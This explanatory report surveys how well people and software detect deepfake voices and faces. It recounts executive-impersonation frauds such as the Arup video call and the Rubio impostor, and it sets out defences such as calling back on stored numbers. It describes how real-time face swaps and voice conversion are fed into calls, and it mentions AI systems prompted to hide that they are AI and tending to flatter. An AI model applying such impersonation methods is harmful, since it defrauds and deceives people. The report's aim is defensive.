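Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, compared generic synthetic voices and voice clones with the same 40 human recordings. One group of listeners called 41% of the generic voices and 81% of the real ones human. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 1.30. A second group called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, and their d′ of 0.10 was indistinguishable from zero.

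The share of real recordings that listeners called human fell from 81% to 62% between the two experiments, even though the recordings were identical. The only change was that the synthetic voices around them were more convincing. Good clones therefore pass as human and also make people doubt real voices. In a third experiment that mixed all three kinds, listeners called 39% of the generic voices, 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human. The paper's d′ of 2.93 for the generic voices in this experiment can't be right, since the percentages imply a value of about 0.9.

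Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study could tell clones from real voices to some extent, while those in Lavan and colleagues' study could not, even though both teams used the same company's cloning tool. The way the clips were prepared probably explains much of the difference. Lavan and colleagues gave the tool around four minutes of speech per person and regenerated any clip with obvious faults. They also removed breaths from every recording and chose human recordings without stumbles, leaving listeners fewer signs of a real person. Barrington and colleagues cloned each voice from two recorded responses and included spontaneous speech.

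### A score below chance

The worst result comes from a study of scam calls. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds each. Half the clips used two generic synthetic voices and half used two American men, all delivering the same scripts about bank fraud, tax trouble and prizes. Participants were right only 37.5% of the time, which the researchers describe as reliably worse than guessing. However, they also report a d′ close to zero, which is what guessing would produce.

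The two figures are consistent because participants could also answer "unsure", and the researchers counted these answers as wrong. Someone who was unsure about a quarter of the clips and guessed at random on the rest would score 37.5% on average. The results for individual clips imply that roughly 12% to 20% of all answers were "unsure", and that roughly 42% to 47% of the others were right. This is a little below half, but with only two synthetic and two human voices, one odd-sounding speaker could account for the gap. The study is therefore better evidence that people couldn't tell synthetic voices from human ones than that they tended to mistake each for the other.

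Participants took pauses, breathing and fillers such as "um" as signs of a human, and smooth or flat delivery as a sign of AI. The researchers had written the same "uh"s and repetitions into the scripts for both kinds of voice, so these cues were useless. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. Participants were often confident when they were wrong. Those who had attended cybersecurity training misjudged an average of 9.6 clips out of 16, barely fewer than the overall average of 10.

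### AI systems in spoken conversation

In all these voice studies, the AI only had to read out words it was given. A system that holds a conversation must also decide what to say and how to say it. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Twenty-eight volunteers recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with them in English or Chinese. Some prompts gave the system a role, such as the volunteer's mother asking about an exam result, and told it not to reveal that it was an AI. Visitors to an online game then listened to the recordings and judged whether the second speaker was human.

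By mid-September 2025, 397 players had made 2,968 judgements. They took the AI systems for human in 7% to 31% of trials, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human in 87% of the English conversations and 70% of the Chinese ones. The researchers had made the AI systems harder to detect by evening out the pauses, discarding recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, and leaving out many human conversations with interruptions, which most of the systems couldn't imitate. The players only listened to recordings and couldn't ask questions of their own.

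| Study | What people heard | Synthetic speech called human | Real speech called human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones, clips of about 5 seconds | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones, one sentence | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic voices, one sentence | 41% | 81% |
| Li and colleagues | AI systems in conversation, 20–60 seconds | 7–31% | 87% (English), 70% (Chinese) |

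The results in the table depend heavily on the task. A clone copies the sound of a real person, and a single sentence leaves little room for mistakes. A conversation lasts longer and requires reactions that suit what the other person has just said. A comparison by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They also had speech generators read out complete two-person dialogues, from scripts either adapted from real conversations or written by GPT-4o. Players recognised 64% of these as synthetic, compared with 84% of the recordings with conversational systems.

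To find out what gave the systems away, Li and colleagues had people rate every recording on 18 qualities. The systems were nearly as good as humans at remembering what the other person had told them and moving logically between points. They fell short in delivery, with regular rhythm, misplaced stress and hardly any "um"s or breaths, and their emotions sounded weak. They also spoke in rather formal sentences, and they agreed, apologised and thanked people too much. For example, when a volunteer mentioned planning five days in Korea, a typical system might call it an amazing, fantastic choice.

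The players most familiar with AI judged 79% of the recordings correctly, compared with 64% for the least familiar. The public may get better at the task as it becomes more familiar with AI, but the systems are improving too. Those in the test are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the voice models of late 2026. Several of the faults were in delivery, which developers can work on directly, so the figure of 7% to 31% is probably too low for current systems.

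### Faces

Newer image generators don't always produce more convincing faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, showed 524 people portraits from one of five generators, mixed with real photographs. Without training, participants classified 57–58% of single images correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, compared with 75–82% for GPT-5 and 88–89% for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024. The newer programs tend to produce faces that look too perfect, like those in an advertisement, and people notice this at a glance. StyleGAN2's mistakes are small and local, such as earrings that don't match.

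A few minutes of training helped if it covered the generator being tested. Accuracy rose from 82% to 94% among participants who had learned about GPT-5's typical faults, and Guo and colleagues found no significant decline among those who returned five months later. People rarely know which program might have made a suspicious face, but general advice was less reliable. It lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion's images from 88% to 81%, perhaps because people looked for faults that those images didn't have.

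These were still images at high resolution, and participants knew that some were fake. On a video call, the viewer can also judge how the face moves, but it may be small and blurred. Barrington and colleagues report that some studies of people talking on video found accuracy only slightly above chance, while a large study of fabricated political speeches found 80% or more. Viewers may know a politician's manner well, but not that of a stranger on a call.

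Reviews of the whole field have similar findings. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), a meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, combined 56 studies of images, video, audio and text. According to Bhatti and colleagues, it concluded that human detection is inconsistent and often not good enough to rely on. Ramos reviewed only studies from 2025 and 2026 and extracted 34 estimates of accuracy. Eight were clearly above 50%, including all three for voices but only two of the 24 for text. People seem to recognise synthetic voices more easily than synthetic writing, although the evidence for voices is only three estimates.

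### A machine's words in a human voice

A relay is harder to catch by ear than an AI-generated voice because a human supplies the voice, emotion and persona. In Li and colleagues' test, AI systems failed mainly on those three and followed a conversation nearly as well as people did. In a relay, the listener hears real breathing and sees a real face, while the content comes from a program that can already pass as human in writing.

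An unaided listener seems less likely to notice that a person is speaking a modern AI's words than to notice the AI's own voice. This is an inference from separate experiments, and only an echoborg study with a current model could test it. Such a study might also find that listeners can notice some signs of relaying. A speaker who repeats an AI's gushing compliment or stiff sentence word for word also takes on part of its persona. People also don't always sound natural when someone else has chosen their words. The human clips in Bhatti and colleagues' study came from men reading a script that included written-in hesitations, and listeners mistook most of those clips for AI.

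## Fraud by impersonating executives, and confirmation through a second channel

People often mistake a cloned voice or a synthetic face for the real thing, so an employee can't safely send money just because the boss appears on a call and asks for it. Criminals impersonated bosses by email long before they had deepfakes, and the usual defence dates from then. The employee contacts the boss through another channel before paying. The best-known deepfake fraud was discovered through such a check, but only after the money had been sent.

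### The Arup call

In January 2024, an employee in the finance department of Arup's Hong Kong office received an email about a secret transaction, purportedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing. ABC 17 News' *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call* carries CNN's account of what followed, based on statements by Hong Kong police officer Baron Chan. The employee put his doubts aside after joining a video call in which he thought he recognised the faces and voices of several colleagues.

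The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, writes that the supposed CFO spent most of the meeting telling the employee to transfer money to various accounts, then ended it in a hurry. The employee then received more instructions by instant message. Within a week he had made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that the employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. The police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press, and by then all 15 transfers had gone through.

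The employee had treated the video call as confirmation of the email. But the invitation to the call came from the person who sent the email, so the call couldn't show whether that person was honest. The Standard adds that the fraudsters contacted Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp and one-to-one video calls. The fraudsters had set up all of these channels, at least four in total. Head office was the first contact the employee chose himself.

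### Recorded or live

Later accounts often describe the Arup meeting as live. Xavier (2025), in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust*, calls it perhaps the first use of several deepfakes in a live business meeting. The Journal of Accountancy's *How CPAs can combat the rising threat of deepfake fraud* opens by mentioning "faked, live video" and then tells the Arup story.

The police gave a different account from the start. Chan told reporters in February 2024 that the fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance and had no dialogue with the victim. RTHK (2024), the city's public broadcaster, quotes him as saying he believed the fraudster downloaded real videos and used AI to add fake voices. That June, the Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator, gave the same explanation and said "there was actually no interaction between the informant and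 the fraudster" during the meeting.

These statements are much better evidence than the later retellings, although the police made them while the investigation was still open. Xavier also wrongly calls the employee a bank manager and says he suspected nothing until the money was gone, which contradicts Chan's account. However, the police explained only the group meeting, and none of these accounts shows whether the one-to-one calls were live.

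A recording can't answer a question, so if the employee had asked the CFO something and waited for a reply, the fraudsters would have had to ignore him or end the call. But an employee in a large meeting with senior managers may have little reason to speak, especially if the CFO does most of the talking and leaves early. Hong Kong police described a second case from May 2024 in which a fake CFO's video call with a trading company employee lasted nearly 30 minutes. The victim lost nearly HK$4 million, and police believe the fraudster again played altered public videos.

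Police in Singapore obtained footage of one such meeting, which is the fullest evidence of how they work. Malay Mail (2026) reports that the fraud began on WhatsApp, where an impostor using the name of the Secretary to the Cabinet told the victim to join a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The victim then received an email from a fraudulent address. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the Zoom call appeared to include Wong, Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and people from the investment firm BlackRock. The host introduced the victim as a private-sector participant, and supposed officials then gave briefings on the Strait of Hormuz.

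Wong's closing remarks acknowledged the victim's attendance, which must have made the meeting seem live. But the fraudsters knew whom they had invited, so they could easily have prepared that clip in advance. The police concluded that the videos were recordings with fake speech laid over them, because the speakers' lips didn't match the words and all the speech came through a single account. In a real meeting, each person's voice would have come through their own account. Afterwards, a fraudster posing as a lawyer contacted the victim separately and persuaded him to transfer money. According to the South China Morning Post, the loss was at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million).

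In both the Arup case and this one, people did the persuading that required a response, by message or as a supposed lawyer, while the synthetic faces only had to perform. A convincing answer from the "lawyer" would therefore have proved that a live human was present, but nothing about the prime minister.

### A second demand and an unexpected question

*Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (Singapore Police Force, 2025) describes an earlier Singapore case that followed almost the same plan. On 24 March 2025, someone posing as the CFO of a multinational company messaged its finance director on WhatsApp about restructuring the regional business. A supposed lawyer then called to stress that the project was confidential, and the fraudsters had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom call with a deepfake of the chief executive.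 On 26 March he sent more than US$499,000 to a local company's account that the fraudsters controlled.

The director realised what had happened on 27 March, when the fraudsters asked for another US$1.4 million. Within a day he alerted his bank, HSBC, which told the police. Most of the money had already moved to Hong Kong, but the police there withheld all of it on 28 March, and Singapore's police seized the rest. In the United States, an FBI team that works with banks to freeze suspicious transfers stopped 58% of the money it pursued in 2025, according to PPC Land. A check made soon after a payment can therefore still recover much of the money.

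The non-disclosure agreement was probably more useful to the fraudsters than the deepfake. It gave the director a reason not to ask a colleague, who might have recognised the scam, or the real CFO, who certainly would have. Fintech News Singapore reports that forged agreements like this were also common in the scam that used Lawrence Wong's image.

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive ended an attempted fraud by asking the caller a question. The caller sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and wanted help with an urgent, confidential transaction. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* reports that the voice imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent, with slight inconsistencies in tone. According to Fortune (2024), the caller hung up after the executive apologised, said he needed to identify him, and asked for the title of a book Vigna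 had recommended a few days earlier.

Unlike the Arup meeting, this was a live exchange, and the fake voice was good enough to get through part of it. The odd intonation made the executive suspicious, and he confirmed his suspicion by asking the question. Fortune also mentions a similarly elaborate attempt to impersonate Mark Read, the head of the advertising group WPP, which failed too.

A finance employee in China's Shaanxi province was persuaded by a video of her boss to transfer 1.86 million yuan, about $258,000. According to the Journal of Accountancy, she phoned him to verify the transaction only after sending the money. The call exposed the fraud, and the police arranged an emergency freeze on much of the money.

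### Impersonating officials

Some impostors want access more than immediate payment. In mid-June 2025, someone opened a Signal account under the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to impersonate Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio*, which draws on a State Department cable, reports that the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. Fortune (2025) reports that the cable went to all US embassies and consulates as a warning.

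Faking a voicemail takes only a script and a cloned voice, since the listener can't interrupt. In May 2025, the FBI warned about AI-generated voice messages impersonating senior officials. Its December update, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, dates the activity back to at least 2023. The impostors typically start with a text, chat briefly about a subject the target knows well, and almost immediately suggest moving to an encrypted app. There they may propose a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board.

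The impersonators ask for money, copies of passports, introductions to other people and authentication codes. The codes can let them connect their own device and copy the victim's contacts, or take over the account entirely. After a takeover, the next target receives a message from an official's or a friend's real account, so checking the sender's address would not reveal the fraud.

### How much money these frauds take

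The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and, for the first time, shows how many mention AI. The category closest to the Arup case is *business email compromise*, in which criminals take over or imitate a business contact's account to get a payment.

| Reported in 2025 | All complaints | All losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints |
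|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Impersonation of government | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7.1 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 | $632 million |
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | 22,364 | $893 million |

Complaints mentioning AI account for about 1% of the losses in the first two categories. Losses in the 135 business cases totaled only slightly more than Arup lost in one week. The average loss in these cases, about $224,000, was nearly twice the average for business email compromise as a whole, but a few large cases could explain the difference.

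These figures may be far too low for AI-assisted fraud in general. PPC Land points out that the FBI's analysts apply the AI label only when the victim's complaint mentions AI, and victims who don't realise a voice was synthetic won't mention it. For deepfake calls, the figures could be too low or too high, because the label also covers emails written with a chatbot.

Private estimates are much higher. The Journal of Accountancy cites one by the consulting firm Deloitte, in which AI-generated fraud in the United States grows by 32% a year, from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. At that rate, it would have cost about $21 billion in 2025, slightly more than the losses people reported to the FBI for all internet crime. This is possible because many victims never report a fraud, but actual losses to AI-generated fraud would have to be 24 times the reported losses.

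beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises a lower estimate of $6.3 billion for 2025, by the Consumer Federation of America. The federation puts the cost of all online crime at about seven times what people reported to the FBI, and its AI figure is also about seven times the FBI's. It therefore appears to be the FBI's figure multiplied by a general allowance for unreported crime, with no separate evidence about AI.

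Companies that sell identity checks often publish growth rates instead. One of them, Sumsub, found four times as many deepfakes in 2024 as in 2023. The Hong Kong legislator who questioned the government in June 2024 cited a study reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city. The police answered that they had received three cases of deepfake fraud since they began counting in 2023. The government later also reported three cases for January to November 2024. Identity-checking companies see attempts that never reach the police, so their growth rates don't necessarily conflict with the official counts. But a tenfold rise from a very small number can still be a small number, and the official counts are a more reliable starting point for losses.

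### How calling back works

Security specialists call the basic defence *out-of-band verification*, which means confirming a request through a second channel, separate from the one that carried it. For a payment, the procedure has four steps:

1. The employee pauses the request, however urgent it sounds.
2. The employee ignores every phone number, link and address that came with it.
3. The employee calls the requester on a number that the company already had on file, and asks whether the request is genuine.
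4. A second person with authority to approve payments reviews the request before the money leaves.

Arup's employee missed the second step. Calling a number in the email's signature, or asking the "lawyer" to vouch for the CFO, only leads back to the fraudsters. Outgoing calls are also safer than incoming ones, because a caller can often fake the number on the recipient's screen, but when the employee dials a stored number, the call goes to whoever holds that number.

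Confirming a request through a second channel means the employee doesn't have to judge the voice. Even a perfect clone of the CFO's voice doesn't help a fraudster who never receives the confirmation call. As Xavier explains, an attacker must control two independent channels at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers control the requester's email in 1 of every 100 payment requests and the requester's phone in 1 of every 1,000. If the two are independent, attackers control both in only 1 of every 100,000 requests.

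The two channels may not be independent. If attackers who break into the email also get control of the phone one time in ten, they control both in 1 of every 1,000 requests, a hundred times as often as if the break-ins were independent. This could happen, for example, when the company's phone system uses the same login as its email, or when someone steals an unlocked phone that gives access to both.

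Calling back also avoids much of the trouble with false positives, because honest requesters confirm the request and the payment goes out a few minutes later. A company can therefore check every large payment, including those nobody finds suspicious. The main drawback is time, but twenty calls a week at five minutes each would take under two hours.

Calling the number on file to confirm a request fails if that number is wrong. A fraudster can first ask the company to update a supplier's contact details, wait a few weeks, and then send a fake invoice. The employee calls the new number, and the fraudster confirms the invoice. Changes to contact details therefore need the same check as payments, with the call made to the old number.

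Criminals can also hijack a genuine number through a *SIM swap*, in which they persuade or bribe a phone company to move the number to their own SIM card so that they receive the owner's calls. The FBI recorded 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million. Those losses are far smaller than the losses from business email compromise, though the figures don't show how many of these criminals were trying to defeat a call-back. Calling an office desk phone or walking over to the person's desk avoids the problem.

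A call-back also verifies only that the executive approves the payment, not that the payment is legitimate. If fraudsters have convinced the real CFO that a fake acquisition is genuine, the CFO will sincerely confirm it. A CFO who is stealing from the company will also confirm the payment.

Requiring a second approver protects against dishonest insiders, because stealing the money then takes two people. It protects against outsiders only if the second person checks the request independently. The Standard reports that the fraudsters told other Arup employees to attend the meeting too. If two approvers had watched the same fake CFO, the second approval would have added no evidence that the request was genuine. The same is true when the second approver simply trusts the first.

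### Code words and personal questions

Sometimes nobody can call back, for example when a relative is using a borrowed phone after an accident. The FBI advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase in advance, and some companies do the same. A correct answer proves that the speaker knows the word. A stranger has a 1 in 2,000 chance of guessing a word chosen at random from a list of 2,000, but may be able to find a pet's name on social media.

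The family should keep the word out of email and chat, where anyone who breaks into an account could find it. They should also replace it after using it on a call, because anyone listening could have heard it. The most likely failure is probably that a caller with a convincing voice cries and says they can't remember the word, and the listener gives in to the pressure because a frightened person might really forget it.

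A personal question like the one asked at Ferrari needs no preparation. Jonathan Marks, a fraud specialist quoted by the Journal of Accountancy, argues that fraudsters can't replicate "the nuance of personal shared experience". This is true of a conversation that left no record. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, an intruder in his mailbox could have found the title, possibly within seconds by using an AI to search the messages.

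A real executive may also forget the answer. Suppose the executive would answer such a question correctly 90% of the time and an impostor 5% of the time. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 18. If half of all secret, urgent requests for money are fraudulent, a caller who answers correctly still has about a 5% chance of being an impostor. That risk may be acceptable for continuing a conversation but not for sending $25 million, so a personal question is more useful for exposing a fraud than for authorizing a payment.

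Code words and personal questions are also vulnerable to the relay attack known from payment cards as mafia fraud. While the employee waits, an accomplice could message the real executive, posing as the employee, and ask the same question. The fraudster would then repeat the executive's answer in the cloned voice. Dialling the executive directly prevents this because the question no longer passes through the fraudster.

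### Checking keys, numbers and accounts

Technology can authenticate a device, a phone number or an account, but the verifier still has to work out who is using it.

Encrypted messaging apps let two contacts compare keys. In Signal, each person's app holds a secret key and a matching public one. The app combines both people's public keys into a 60-digit *safety number*, which should be identical on both phones. If they compare it face to face and it matches, nobody is intercepting their messages, and later messages under the same number come from the account they checked. A display name doesn't prove who the sender is, since anyone can set theirs to marco.rubio@state.gov.

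Two people have to compare safety numbers before an impostor contacts one of them. A foreign minister who had never verified the real Rubio's account would have had nothing to compare the false one with. Reading the digits aloud to a suspicious caller doesn't help, because an impostor's phone shows the matching number for the impostor's own account. The number can change for innocent reasons, such as when a contact reinstalls the app, so people may learn to ignore the warning that it has changed. It also doesn't change when a thief uses the contact's unlocked phone or tricks the contact into linking another device to the account.

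Phone companies in the United States and Canada can authenticate caller ID with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company that originates a call attaches a digital signature, and the company that delivers the call checks it. Each signature carries one of three grades. The highest means that the signing company knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number. The middle grade means that the company knows the customer but has not established that the customer may use the number. The lowest means that the signing company only passed on a call from elsewhere, often from abroad.

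A top-grade signature makes it unlikely that the caller faked the number, but it doesn't identify the person speaking. A fraudster who legitimately rents a number can get the top grade for it. Older parts of the phone network can't carry the signature, so a call without one may still be legitimate. Caller ID authentication is mainly useful for blocking calls that imitate a known number, such as the head office's, and an employee who has decided to call back doesn't need it.

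Video meetings can require participants to sign in. If a company's meeting software marks the CFO as signed in to the company's system, someone with access to the CFO's account has joined. A guest can usually type any name and upload any photo. The Singapore police observed that all the speech came from one account, which suggests that the names displayed in that meeting were not reliable evidence of who had joined.

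Sign-in rules protect meetings that the company hosts, but fraudsters usually send the invitation and so choose the rules. The employee then has to notice that the chief executive appears as a guest or is using an outside account, and treat that as a reason to stop. Even a genuine sign-in doesn't prove who is in the meeting, because someone may have stolen the password or taken over a computer that was already logged in. The account's owner may also let someone else use it, much as the woman in Arizona connected a laptop for a distant worker.

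### Whether employees make the call

Confirmation through a second channel depends on people following the procedure when a senior person is telling them to hurry, and there is little good evidence on how often they do. We can't estimate a rate from published cases, because newspapers cover large losses and a few dramatic escapes but rarely the ordinary call that stops a fake invoice. Complaints to the FBI show that many payments go wrong, but not how many employees received a fake request and checked it.

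In a Deloitte poll of more than 1,000 executives, nearly 26% said that their organisation had experienced one or two deepfake attacks in the previous year. The executives could count only the attacks that someone had recognised, and the figure doesn't show what the employees did. Clay Kniepmann, an accountant interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy, suggests staging mock deepfake attacks on staff, as many firms already do with phishing emails. Such tests would measure the share of employees who call back before paying, at least for people who know that their employer runs them.

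One case suggests that warnings are not enough. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* came out on 12 March 2025, less than two weeks before the finance director received his first message. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore Issues Joint Advisory on AI-Driven Scams Targeting Businesses* summarises the scam it describes: an unsolicited WhatsApp message, a Zoom call with fake executives and an order to transfer company money. It is not known whether the director had read the advisory. If he had, he would still have needed to connect a general warning with a boss he recognised and a confidentiality agreement he had just signed.

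Calling to confirm a payment is less awkward when a fixed rule requires it. An employee who phones the CFO only when something seems odd reveals a suspicion that may turn out to be wrong. If the company requires a call for every payment above a certain amount, nobody has reason to take offence. A payment system can enforce part of this by holding the money until a second person approves the payment. It can't easily verify that anyone made the call, since an employee in a hurry can tick the box without phoning.

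### Authorising a payment and giving an opinion

For a payment, it rarely matters who wrote the request. If a chatbot drafted the CFO's email and the CFO confirms it when the employee calls the number on file, the CFO has authorized the transfer and is as responsible for it as if they had written the email themselves.

Now suppose the company's board calls the CFO on the same number to ask whether an acquisition is sensible. The board wants the CFO's own judgement, since it could ask a chatbot itself. The call reaches the right person, but the CFO may be reading a chatbot's answer from a screen. Calling again to ask "Was that really your view?" would add little, because a CFO who had passed off the chatbot's opinion could say yes.

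Confirmation through a second channel also fails to detect coached testimony. Nobody in the English court doubted that the man in the smart glasses was Laimonas Jakstys, and he would have confirmed every answer he gave. Calling his stored number would have reached the phone in his jacket, which his coach was using to prompt him.

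## Testing during a call whether a face or voice is synthetic

Calling back works only if the verifier already has a number to call. A bank opening an account for a new customer or an employer interviewing a stranger doesn't have one, so they have to judge from the call itself whether the face and voice are real. People do this badly without help. Software can help through *passive detection*, which looks for signs of synthesis while the person talks normally, or through a *challenge-response test*, which sets the person a random task that is easy for a human and hard for a generator, such as whispering a sentence or turning their head.

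### How a synthetic face or voice enters a call

A *real-time deepfake* is a synthetic face or voice that software generates during the call. The usual way to fake a face is a *face swap*. The software finds the operator's face in each webcam frame, generates the target's face with the same expression and angle, and pastes it over the original. The hair, hands and room normally remain the operator's own.

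Researchers often test two free programs, DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion. DeepFaceLive needs a separate model for each target. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz, 2025) reports that training one takes at least 5,000 images, which would be hard to collect for a bank manager, but that the program comes with models for 30 celebrities. FaceFusion needs only a few photos.

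The operator sends the result to a *virtual camera*, a program that appears in the computer's list of webcams. Zoom or a bank's identity check reads from it as it would from a real camera. The operator doesn't have to break into a server or tamper with the network, as *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) points out.

*Voice conversion* does the same for sound. The operator speaks, and the software repeats the words in the target's voice but keeps the operator's accent. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) notes that some converters can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. The output enters the call through a virtual microphone.

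A live voice converter can't wait for the end of a sentence, so it works in short chunks. *MeanVC* (2025) waits 160 milliseconds for a chunk to fill and takes another 52 to convert it on a single processor core. The total of 212 milliseconds is about as long as the normal gap between turns in conversation. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay of only 77 milliseconds. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) overlaps the chunks to smooth the joins between them, and can imitate voices that were not in its training data.

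With these tools, a live person still chooses the words. A chatbot can also write the replies, with a speech generator reading them out. The tests below check for a synthetic face or voice in both cases, so a positive result doesn't show whether a person or a chatbot chose the words.

### Passive detection and unfamiliar generators

A typical face detector crops the face from a few dozen frames of video, scores each crop and averages the scores. Most current detectors learned from examples in FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection in which every fake is a generated face pasted into a real frame, so they became good at detecting traces of the join. Newer generators leave no join because they produce the entire frame.

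*TwinD* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 detectors on 19 collections of real and fake faces. The best detector had an average AUC of 0.962 on the ten collections of pasted faces, but none averaged above 0.781 on the five collections of fully generated faces. Detectors designed for AI-generated images in general averaged at most 0.738 on the fully generated faces.

Detectors do worse on the newest generators. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) made 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer, using seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Nine detectors had AUCs between 0.440 and 0.697 on these clips. One of them, DFD-FCG, had scored 0.943 on an older collection but scored 0.498 on this one, about the same as guessing. On clips from the commercial generators its AUC was 0.345, so it usually rated a fake video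 as more genuine than a real one.

However, these generators are too slow for a live call. On a high-end graphics card, the fastest open-source one took about 3 minutes to make a five-second clip, and the slowest took 33. A fraudster could use such clips in a prepared meeting like the one that fooled Arup's employee, but couldn't make one quickly enough to answer a question.

Detectors also struggle with tools that do run live. Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, tested ten detectors from 2018 to 2023 on several kinds of fake. The best detector's average AUC was 0.725, and AUCs on FaceFusion's swaps ranged from 0.47 to 0.81. Human ratings of the same clips had an AUC of 0.931, but each clip's rating was an average over about 17 people, whereas one person on a call has to judge alone.

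Tests on laboratory collections may overstate how well detectors work. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test on deepfakes that people shared on social media in 2024. Freely available detectors lost about half their AUC, which would reduce an excellent detector to guessing, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. One likely reason for the drop is *shortcut learning*, which *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) discusses. If the real and fake files in a collection differ in some accidental way, such as their compression, a detector can score well by learning that difference without learning to recognise forgery.

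Better training can close much of the gap. Yermakov and colleagues built a detector, TwinD, and trained it partly on real frames that they had altered. They passed some frames through an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Most recent generators end with a similar rebuilding step, which leaves faint traces regardless of the earlier steps. In other frames, they blended a round patch from an altered copy into the original, to imitate the seam around a pasted face.

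TwinD's average AUC was 0.981 on pasted faces and 0.956 on fully generated ones, including fakes from generators it wasn't trained on. On the DF26 clips it reached 0.958, compared with 0.697 for the best earlier face detector and 0.876 for the best general detector of AI-generated images. So a detector can work on new generators, at least while those generators keep the rebuilding step. But all 19 collections consist of finished recordings or images, not live calls.

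A detector with an AUC of 0.956 also makes many mistakes. Under the bell-curve assumption, it catches about 78% of fakes when set to flag 5% of real people, and about 53% when set to flag only 1%. A detector with an AUC of 0.697 catches 18% at the 5% setting.

A detector set to a 5% false positive rate may exceed that rate during a call. In *RoboFake*, Chen and Xu (2026) set six detectors to flag 5% of real frames, then cropped, resized and re-encoded the same real videos. The detectors then flagged between 7% and 15% of the frames. Video calls also resize and compress the picture. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes, and 2% of callers are fake. If the false positive rate rises from 5% to 15%, the share of flagged callers who are fake falls from 27% to 11%.

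Chen and Xu focused mainly on a different attack, in which a lifelike robot with someone's face sits in front of a genuine camera, so the video contains no edited pixels. Today's robot faces look obviously artificial, yet two of the six detectors flagged fewer than 7% of the frames showing one. Three others flagged nearly all of them. But when the researchers hid everything except the face, three of the six detectors gave the physical robot a higher fake score than a synthesised video of the same robot. Those scores seem to reflect the robot's strange looks, which a more realistic robot wouldn't have.

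### Where the eyes go

Kohler and colleagues looked for a sign in the person's gaze rather than in flaws in the image. In conversation, people look at the other person's face more while listening than while speaking. On a one-to-one video call, the verifier's software knows roughly what the other person sees because it is sending that picture, so it can check whether their gaze changes in this way as they speak and listen.

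The software estimates the direction of the person's gaze from the video and uses it to calculate where on the screen they are looking. It then measures the distance from that point to six points on the verifier's face, such as the tip of the nose, and records who is speaking. A neural network analyses about a minute of these measurements at a time. The estimated point is off by 42 millimetres on average, so the method can detect whether someone is looking at a face but can hardly distinguish which part of it they are looking at.

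To test the method, the researchers recorded 47 volunteers in conversations of about 11 minutes and made two face-swapped versions of each recording. Overall accuracy was 82%, compared with the 67% a detector would have scored by always answering "fake", since two-thirds of the videos were fake. Accuracy depended heavily on the face-swapping tool. It was 99% for FaceShifter, which works from a single photo and tends to produce lifeless eyes, and 73% for DeepFaceLive.

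Even slight glare on glasses made the gaze estimates very inaccurate. The researchers also warn that the software could mistake people for deepfakes if they have a squint or their gaze differs for social reasons. It might make the same mistake with a real person who keeps glancing at notes.

### Detection inside the phone network

A phone company could screen calls for synthetic voices before they reach anyone. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that does this on cheap hardware without a graphics card. The prototype can log a suspicious call, challenge the caller or end the call.

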